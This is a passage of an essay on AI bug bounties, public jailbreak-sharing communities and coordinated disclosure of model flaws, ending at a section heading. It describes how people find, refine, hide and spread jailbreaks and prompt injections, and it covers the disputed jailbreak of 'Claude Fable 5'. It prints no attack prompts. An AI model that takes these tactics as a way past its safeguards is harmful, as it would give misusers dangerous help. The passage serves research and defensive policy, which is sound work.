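Because the test in the biology bounties is fixed in advance, their organizers don't have to decide how much evidence a report needs. That question is hard when researchers can report any kind of misbehavior. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-ended bounty whose organizers had to answer it in two days.

The bounty took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. It targeted OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful prompts and answers. Participants wrote *flaw reports*, which are documented arguments that a model behaves outside its stated purpose or limits in more than one isolated case. Reviewers judged whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model's documentation.

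In total, 495 people took part and produced 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report showed only one example of a known kind of failure, usually a jailbreak prompt that had produced one harmful answer. In ordinary software, one working example is normally enough to prove a fault. But language models are already known to fail sometimes, so one more failure doesn't contradict a model's documentation.

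Showing that a model has a systematic flaw, or failure region, takes many prompts, including the ones where the model behaved well. If a model fails on 1% of prompts of some kind, a person who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.99^100). A report containing only that failure would look the same as one from a model that fails on half of such prompts. The DEF CON software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only their failures.

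Many participants were used to software bugs and found this frustrating. On the first day, the organizers added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 reward for systematic flaws. Participants then realized they could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. By the end of the day, the organizers had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

One security engineer's experience suggests the small reward was still worthwhile. He first submitted single jailbreaks and was annoyed when reviewers rejected them. He earned some $50 rewards, then was annoyed again when the rules changed. After several discussions with the reviewers, he produced systematic evidence that won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend that developers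 reward some single failures, within limits, while aiming mainly for systematic ones.

The legal-advice finding came from a policy researcher. OLMo's *model card*, the document describing its purpose and limits, could be read as supporting every common use of a language model, including legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and sometimes made things up. The organizers changed the card to say that the model was not for legal advice. They had in mind lawyers who had already filed court documents containing cases that chatbots had invented.

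This is a fairly weak repair, because it may deter responsible users who read the card but didn't change the model's answers. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who lacks the expertise to judge reports in some field should go further, ruling out use in that field and training the model to refuse it.

Reading the reports also exposed a mistake in the setup. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This was more permissive than the organizers had expected and made jailbreaks easier. The reviewers could understand many reports only by examining how the two models interacted, which participants could not see.

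### Testing the 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a numerical standard of evidence. A prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent or steals data must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of test runs, so suppose that a reviewer makes ten independent runs and accepts the report if at least five succeed. For an attack that truly works with probability r, the chance of acceptance is

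P(accepted) = Σ C(10, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(10 − k), summed from k = 5 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed.

| True success rate of the attack | Chance that at least 5 of 10 runs succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 99% |

An attack that works 20% of the time would therefore almost always fail this check. Yet if 1,000 people's agents read a web page containing it, it would hijack about 200 of them. Ten runs are also too few to tell reliably whether an attack works at least half the time. The reviewer would reject 38% of attacks that work exactly half the time and accept 37% of those that work only 40% of the time. With 100 runs and a threshold of 50 successes, the chance of accepting the 40% attack drops to about 3%.

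The rule does save reviewers a lot of work. Brown and Jaycox explain that when Google's staff can't reproduce a fault, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault happens only about once in a hundred tries. Ten runs have about a 10% chance of showing a fault that rare. A reviewer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance, which is a lot of work for a report that may be worthless.

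The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the 50% threshold far too high, because some faults can do substantial damage even if they are reproducible in only one scenario. It applies the threshold to every submission, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection and data theft. The essay also quotes an exception in the program's rules for high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result isn't a fluke.

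A better rule would probably consider both the success rate and the harm, and would ask the researcher to submit logs of the runs. If someone logs 100 attempts with 20 successes, the true rate is very likely between about 13% and 29%, so the result clearly isn't a fluke, and a reviewer could check the logs and repeat a few runs. A 20% rate would hardly matter for a rude answer, but I'd want the developer to know about an attack that empties a user's inbox that often.

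### How much the programs have paid

The essay also criticizes OpenAI's safety program for having paid only six rewards. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The essay gives three possible explanations: OpenAI's systems were already robust, too few people knew about the program, or the company was keeping payments down. It calls the first the most likely but notes that outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why.

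The count of six rewards is hard to interpret without knowing how long the program had been running. The essay gives a start date of July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public program in March 2026. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found two rewards, averaging $500, within days of that launch. If all six rewards came after the launch, in the roughly four to ten weeks before the essay appeared, the program was paying about three to six a month. If the count began in July 2025, the rate was less than one a month.

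For comparison, Quinn counted 417 rewards in about three years of OpenAI's security bounty, or about 12 a month. The average payment over the latest three months was $590.95. The safety program was probably paying less often, but because it was new, comparing the raw totals exaggerates the gap.

Google's figures suggest that how a company runs a bounty makes a large difference. In the first year of its AI rewards, Google received over 140 reports, about one in six of which led to a fix, and paid more than $50,000, or around $360 per report. In April 2025 it held an invite-only AI hacking event in Tokyo. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* counts over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards from that event, or roughly $5,700 per report. The event seems to account for most of the $430,000 that Google had paid for AI faults by that October. Most of these faults were probably security faults,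 given what Google pays for, so the figures are less informative about jailbreaks.

For jailbreaks, the pay per hour can be poor. The $55,000 from Anthropic's demo works out at about $15 per hour of participants' time. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, even the $50,000 reward in OpenAI's Bio Bounty pays less than $14 an hour, and newer classifiers may be harder to beat. Skilled people can expect to do better than the average, and some take part for the challenge or the reputation. Still, a low payout total could mean that experts have decided their time is better spent elsewhere, such as on prize contests. One such contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, has $300,000 in prize money, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

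Secrecy makes these programs harder to judge. The April terms of OpenAI's Bio Bounty put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may not reveal the test questions or any details of the classifiers. These restrictions have a good reason, because a published universal jailbreak would help people who want to make weapons. But they also stop participants from telling other developers about a technique that might work on their models, or from disputing a rejection in public. Google is much less restrictive about the faults it pays for. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google does ask for time to fix a fault before anyone publishes it.

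The companies could publish more without revealing any jailbreaks. The essay calls for examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons and reward amounts. Even a yearly count of reports, confirmed faults and fixes would help outsiders tell whether a bounty finds few faults because the model is robust or because the bounty is neglected.

### AI-written reports

Software bounties ran into another problem in 2025 and 2026, when AI tools made it very easy to write convincing reports of bugs that don't exist. Zheng and colleagues describe reports with fabricated evidence that take reviewers hours to disprove. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the open-source project curl, publicly complained about the time these reports wasted.

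Several programs have since restricted who can report and what evidence they need:

- By mid-May 2026, GitHub required a working demonstration of real security impact, and gave merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings.
- In July, GitHub (2026) cut its public reward for a critical fault to a flat $10,000 and created an invite-only tier that pays $30,000 or more. Newcomers get up to four submissions on the public program while they build a track record.
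- Google's open-source bounty began to require stronger proof for some tiers, such as a merged patch, according to a statement that Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* quotes. In October, Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reported a freeze of the program.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new reports for a time, as SecurityWeek reported in 2026.

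AI tools also help people find real bugs. GitHub welcomes reports written with AI if the researcher has checked them, and Google expected its total rewards in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. But reports have become much easier to generate, and checking them still takes an expert's time.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI could also do the checking, using 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which reviewers had rejected 1,400. GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. If a program received 1,000 reports and only 100 were valid, a filter with these rates would pass about 91 valid reports and 650 invalid ones, raising the valid share only from 10% to 12%. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and newer ones could well do better, especially if they can run the code in a report instead of just reading it.

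Bounties for model behavior seem at least as exposed to this. A software reviewer can demand a working exploit and run it once, while a reviewer of model behavior may need dozens of runs and then has to decide whether the answer was harmful. People at DEF CON could already mass-produce $50 jailbreaks in a day, and AI tools can now write both the prompts and the reports. The application process for the biology bounties keeps out most such submissions, but a public program such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has to rely on its evidence rules. This is the best argument I can see for a strict reproducibility threshold.

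Another defense is to give priority to people with a good record, as GitHub now does and as McGregor and colleagues also recommend, but this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes and found that reviewers tended to favor the reporter with the higher reputation. Newcomers who know a great deal about medicine or Welsh may be the most likely to find failures that the usual bug hunters miss.

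## Public communities that share jailbreak prompts

Bug bounties reject most jailbreaks, but people look for them anyway and post the ones that work on Reddit, X (formerly Twitter), the chat platform Discord and websites that collect prompts. In effect, thousands of people are searching for the kinds of input that make models fail, without anyone coordinating them, and developers can read much of what they find for free.

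### How a shared prompt spreads

In these communities, someone posts a prompt that got past a model's safeguards. Others try it and say in the comments whether it worked, and on some sites they also vote on it. If the prompt works, people adapt it for newer models and repost it on other sites. When it stops working, they switch to another.

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues were the first to measure this process systematically. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites, or included in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them.

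At least 803 accounts shared a jailbreak prompt, and about 79% of them did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each, or about 250 in total. This means 3.5% of the accounts posted roughly 18% of the jailbreaks. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models such as GPT-4.

Most prompts didn't spread widely. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording, and 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. These small families averaged two accounts sharing them, two sites or servers, and 42 days in circulation. Larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sites or servers, and 208 days. People probably pass on what works, though a prompt that many people see also has more chances to be improved.

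New families of prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. But one family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Developers can block prompts they see on Reddit, so people who want to keep using a prompt have a reason to keep it private.

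Five of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had an attack success rate above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked that whole time, because the rates were measured on fixed versions of the models from March 2023, and OpenAI's later updates blocked most of the prompts that were retested. The rates also make the prompts look more dangerous than they were. The test questions covered 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, including legal opinions and health advice as well as malware, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak.

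Votes help to decide which prompts most people try. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes from the website JailbreakChat to simulate those choices. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) assumes that on any given day a user picks prompt i with probability

P(i) = v_i / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_m),

where v_i is the prompt's net vote count and m is the number of prompts on the site. If three prompts have 600, 300 and 100 net votes, 60% of users pick the first. By blocking that prompt, a developer would stop 60% of the copied attempts, but only until the votes shift to another. In the simulation, one prompt after another rises and comes to dominate. Real users may behave differently, for example by choosing whatever people are discussing that day.

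### Who takes part and why

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men. The team approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed.

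Most participants did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also worried about AI. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could break the safeguards immediately, so that nobody would believe OpenAI had its models under control. Another wanted to warn software companies that some products were unsafe to build while prompt injection had no fix. Some hoped to get a job in the field, and many valued the attention. One participant's post, which involved nothing dangerous, reached about 100,000 people.

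A typical attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Few people kept organized records, so most of the knowledge was in screenshots scattered across the internet. A handful of enthusiasts became important simply because they collected examples in one place. One interviewee thought the active group on Twitter was "at most like a dozen people".

All 28 interviewees said they meant no harm, but people who plan to commit crimes are unlikely to share their methods openly or agree to an interview. The study is good evidence about the people who publish jailbreaks, but it can't show who copies those prompts.

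By 2024, trying to get around a chatbot's refusal had become quite common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 regular users they then surveyed, about a quarter had tried jailbreaking, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. That works out at roughly one UK adult in 11.

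But the definition was very broad. Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether they had tried to make it answer anyway. Someone who rephrased a harmless medical question after a refusal would count. That person is also, in a sense, reporting a false positive, and would probably never think to post the prompt on a jailbreak forum.

### What chat logs add to the forums

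If millions of people try to get around refusals and only a few hundred accounts post about it, most attempts leave a trace only in the developer's logs. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for them in LMSYS and WildChat, the two public collections of conversations mentioned earlier. Nobody had asked these users to attack the models. The search had four steps:

1. Take the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful.
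2. Run the prompts through a model with light safety training, and keep the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful answer. This removes openly harmful requests that even a weak safeguard would refuse.
3. Read about 200 of these prompts by hand and define the tactics in them. This gave 35.
4. Have GPT-4 look for those tactics and for new ones in all the prompts, then merge tactics with similar definitions.

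The method found 5,688 distinct tactics in the logs, but only 510 in a set of 666 shared jailbreak prompts, apparently an early version of Shen and colleagues' collection. The logs contained 11 times as many tactics, but also 25 times as many prompts. New tactics get rarer as a sample grows, so it is hard to tell whether ordinary users are more inventive than forum members. Both groups showed more variety than researchers, who used just 280 tactics in a benchmark of 1,400 prompts.

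The two log collections overlapped surprisingly little. LMSYS contained 2,526 tactics and WildChat 3,903, so if the combined total is 5,688, only about 741 appeared in both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same calculation here gives 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,300 tactics in all, more than half of them in neither collection. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that every tactic was equally likely to turn up, and GPT-4 may have described one tactic in several ways, which would inflate the total. Still, a developer who studied only one collection would have missed many of the tactics in the other.

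*WildTeaming at Scale* tested whether this variety matters in practice by having a language model combine the tactics into new attacks. Against GPT-4, these attacks worked for 80% of the harmful requests in a standard test, about the same as the 79% for PAIR, an existing automated method. When the goal was to find between one and five clearly different attacks in 30 tries, the new method succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 45% for PAIR. The second comparison seems more relevant because a developer who fixes one attack also needs to know about the others.

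A company that runs a chatbot could search its own logs in the same way, without waiting for anyone to post. The logs are much larger than any forum, but they lack comments saying which prompts worked. Finding a new jailbreak in them depends on automated filters, and the search would miss any jailbreak that the moderation tool in the first step fails to flag.

### Pliny the Liberator and Claude Fable 5

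One of the best-known people in this community posts as Pliny the Liberator. Pliny has worked with AI companies, including OpenAI, according to Europa Press's *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Europa Press reported three days later that Pliny had broken its safeguards within 48 hours.

Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 with the help of AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published a text of about 120,000 characters that they said was the model's system prompt.

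Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It gave SecurityWeek several reasons:

- Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses are separate from the model and still worked.
- Fable 5 had not written some of the answers.
- The answers it had written contained only general information that was already public.

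The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. This is plausible, because Fable 5 automatically passes requests in sensitive areas to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treated the bypass as a fact.

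Part of this dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But its June 30 post lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of Fable 5's defenses. By that description, talking the model out of a refusal defeats a safeguard, although a less important one than the classifiers. The same post classifies the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far as "minor", which seems fairer than saying they aren't jailbreaks.

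Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the rest of the dispute. Screenshots are single examples, like the reports that the DEF CON reviewers sent back. Pliny would need to pass something like the test in the biology bounties to demonstrate a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's review relies on logs that outsiders can't check, and the company has a stake in the result.

Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding one, though the company expected that someone eventually would. The reports of Pliny's screenshots don't contradict Anthropic's June 30 claim. But Anthropic can only report the jailbreaks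 it knows about, and members of a private Discord server who had found a universal one would have good reason to keep it secret.

Other testers found more jailbreaks than the one that made the news. 0DIN, a security company that tests models against a catalog of known attacks, found 11 that worked on Fable 5 before the US government's order cut its testing short, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. This suggests that known attacks are becoming much less effective, but 11 is a minimum because the testing was incomplete, and the counts don't show how serious each jailbreak is. 0DIN blames Pliny's post for the order, whereas Anthropic traces it to the report from Amazon.

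### Does open sharing help developers or misusers more?

The argument for open sharing is that it warns every developer for free, which the secrecy rules of the biology bounties prevent. Inie and colleagues found that collections of jailbreaks on social media quickly became a resource for the models' developers. One professional red teamer, whose team had an academic framework for attacking AI systems, described starting over and doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Public posts also let outsiders test a company's claims about its safeguards.

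One objection to sharing jailbreaks publicly is that people who want to misuse a model can read the same posts. One of the interviewees had received a complaint from someone who thought that publicizing jailbreaks was making them a new craze. Sharing also undermines one of the main ways safeguards work, which is to make jailbreaks take a lot of work to find. In Anthropic's public demo in 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours and found one clear universal jailbreak. That much work would deter most people, but if the person who found the jailbreak had posted it, everyone else could have used it after a few minutes of reading.

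The balance depends on how many people get a working prompt and how long it keeps working. Public sharing leads to less total exposure when

N_public × T_public < N_private × T_private,

where N is the number of people with the prompt and T is the number of days before the developer blocks it. Suppose a private server with 200 members keeps a prompt secret for 142 days, the time one of Shen and colleagues' families took to get from Discord to Reddit. That is 28,400 person-days. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members in 2023, so if all of them saw the prompt at once, the developer would have to block it within about two days to keep the exposure lower. If people on the private server were ten times as likely to misuse it, the developer would have about three weeks.

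These numbers are assumed, and the studies described here don't measure how often people used shared prompts to do real harm. But the calculation shows why people can reasonably disagree about posting prompts publicly. Someone who thinks developers fix flaws within hours will see a post as a warning, while someone who thinks fixes take months will see it as help for criminals.

Developers also get less warning than they used to from watching the forums. When prompts took 23 days to get from Reddit and Discord to the websites, developers who watched the forums had that long before the prompts reached a new audience. From September 2023, though, websites supplied more than 75% of the new jailbreak prompts each month, and two of the later large families appeared only on one website, FlowGPT. Some users had begun to package a prompt with a model, so visitors didn't need to know how the jailbreak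 worked.

A fix by one developer doesn't protect the others. Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other companies. On Google's PaLM 2, the most effective prompt had a success rate of 91%, compared with 53% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Google and OpenAI can both learn about a jailbreak from a public post, but the post also helps people attack products whose developers don't read the forums. Some models can be downloaded, and nobody can force people who already have a copy to install a safer version.

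Anthropic's draft system for scoring jailbreaks has four criteria, one of which is how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak therefore gets a higher severity score if it is widely available online than if it is private. As a result, the company may respond faster to a jailbreak that has been posted publicly, partly because the post has made the problem worse.

Openly sharing a jailbreak that reveals nothing dangerous seems to do more good than harm. Sharing a universal jailbreak that gives detailed help with weapons is much harder to justify, since a single reader could do enormous damage before the developer reacts. Reporting it privately to the developer would avoid most of that risk, but only if someone there reads the report. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to four model developers, including OpenAI, and only LMSYS had acknowledged them by the time they submitted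 their paper.

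## Disclosure by outside researchers

Security researchers have long used *coordinated disclosure* as the standard way to report a fault to a company they don't work for. The researcher tells the developer first and publishes only after an agreed time or a fix. AI developers have adopted parts of this practice. In June 2026, a report that began as a private disclosure ended with the US government restricting Anthropic's newest models.

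### How it works in software

Suppose a researcher finds a security hole in a web browser. The usual steps are:

1. The researcher reports the hole privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it.
2. The two sides agree on a deadline, often 90 days.
3. The vendor confirms the hole and releases a patch.
4. The researcher publishes the finding and gets the credit, and users learn why they should install the patch.

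A disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to fix a security flaw before criminals learn about it. It also keeps the vendor from leaving the flaw unfixed indefinitely while the researcher stays quiet.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the institutions that have developed around this practice over 30 years. A public catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known security flaw its own number, and a related system scores its severity. If a flaw affects several vendors' products, a coordinator can contact all of them. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

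In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days, the standard period for disclosing software flaws, before publishing.

### Why models fit the process badly

One bad answer from a model proves little, as the DEF CON participants learned, whereas a given version of a browser usually either has a security hole or doesn't. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Even thousands of missed emails may lead only to an update of the training data, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Some outputs are also so bad that a developer won't accept them even once, so someone has to judge reports case by case.

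Repairs are less clear-cut too, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its first bounty. A developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. People mostly use models on the developer's servers, often without knowing the exact version, so once the developer changes the model, a researcher may be unable to show that the original failure was real.

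When a model runs on a developer's servers, a fix protects all users at once, whereas users of ordinary software have to install it. A researcher can therefore publish soon after the fix without endangering people who are slow to update.

Several developers may also have to fix the same flaw, as with the ChatGPT jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models. In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the researcher Ruth Appel attributes such overlap to similar training data or designs. Suppose five developers share a flaw, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five finish in time is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Publishing at the deadline would therefore probably expose at least one unfixed product, while waiting for the slowest developer would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

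### A disclosure process for model flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose a version for AI, *coordinated flaw disclosure*. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope, which includes bias as well as security faults. The developer first publishes a detailed model card, stating what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the company won't fix within a year. A report then goes through four steps:

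1. The researcher submits example prompts and the outputs the model should not have given, and argues that they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks whether the examples support the argument and whether the behavior is in scope. It can ask for more data.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can look at the developer's confidential data without showing it to the researcher.
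4. If the report succeeds, its examples go into the developer's tests. The developer reruns them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version can come back in another.

The DEF CON bounty described earlier judged reports against a model card in much the same way.

The panel would be most useful in disputes about statistics. One sample card in the proposal is for a malware detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 harmless files and the detector flags five. At the card's rate, about one false alarm would be expected, and five or more would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time, so this looks like a clear violation. But if the researcher had tried 50,000 files and submitted a selection, about 50 false alarms would be expected, and five would prove nothing. Often only the developer has enough data to tell which is the case, and it has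 a stake in the answer.

The biggest weakness I see is that the developer writes the card, so a company that promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people rely on the model for it, whatever the developer intended. Someone would still have to set the threshold, and usually only the developer knows how people use its product.

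### Safe harbor

Researchers who test whether a chatbot will help with a crime usually break its terms of service, so the company could close their accounts or even sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by delaying work, sharing findings only with close contacts or choosing less sensitive topics. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they show that some researchers fear reprisals but don't measure how much research this fear prevents.

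The paper asks AI companies for a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. It has two parts:

- **Legal:** the company won't take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules.
- **Technical:** the company won't suspend accounts for such research.

The technical part, protecting researchers from account bans, is harder to put into practice. A researcher asking about bioweapons looks the same in the logs as someone who wants one. If anybody could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, bans would stop working. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching works well for academics but not for hobbyists, who find many of the jailbreaks.

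By 2026 outside researchers had some legal protection, but it often had a gap for jailbreaks. In the May 2026 policy for its general bug bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who try in good faith to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. The company alone decides what counts as good faith, and it doesn't promise to leave accounts open. It also excludes jailbreaks from the policy's scope and asks people to report them by email instead, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who look for them.

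HackerOne published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it and make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party pursues claims over authorized research. The safe harbor covers more of what Longpre and colleagues asked for than Anthropic's policy does, though it applies only to systems the adopting company owns or controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still warned in August that safe harbors may not clearly cover jailbreak research.

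### Where to send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs or have no such program. Google instead offers the thumbs-down form in its products, but users get no acknowledgment and have no place to describe the jailbreak method. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

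Understaffing could explain the silence, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also contribute. A developer that documents a risk creates a record that could later help someone prove negligence. This explanation is speculative, and both of them report jailbreaks themselves, so they are giving the reporters' side. They also slightly overstate the problem when they say that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, although submitting it doesn't guarantee a response.

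Reporting a flaw to several developers takes more work than reporting it to one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left details such as its version to a free-text field.

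The team's own tool, also called FLARE-AI, turns one set of answers into a standard report that it can send to several organizations. One is CERT/CC, whose experts review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the July 2026 release as still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. The tool could spare researchers a lot of repeated paperwork, but developers still have to act on the reports.

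### How a report took Claude Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defense program. Fable 5 went to the public, with stronger safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace what happened next:

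- **The private report:** Amazon promptly told Anthropic.
- **Thursday, June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.
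- **Friday, June 12:** The government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had taken them offline by 10 p.m.

The controls banned foreign nationals from using the models without government approval. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the country, so the ban also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone.

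Amazon's report may not have been the only trigger. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. about a "national security threat", with no further details.

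The government gave its reasons mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration also reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

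If one team finds a bypass within days, others probably can too. But that justifies a shutdown only if the bypass gives adversaries something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The company had fought with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and officials were unhappy about how widely it had shared Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) relayed another outlet's report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though that outlet could not establish what evidence there was. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some limits on AI exports, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the decision. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI,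 thought the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

### Was the finding dangerous?

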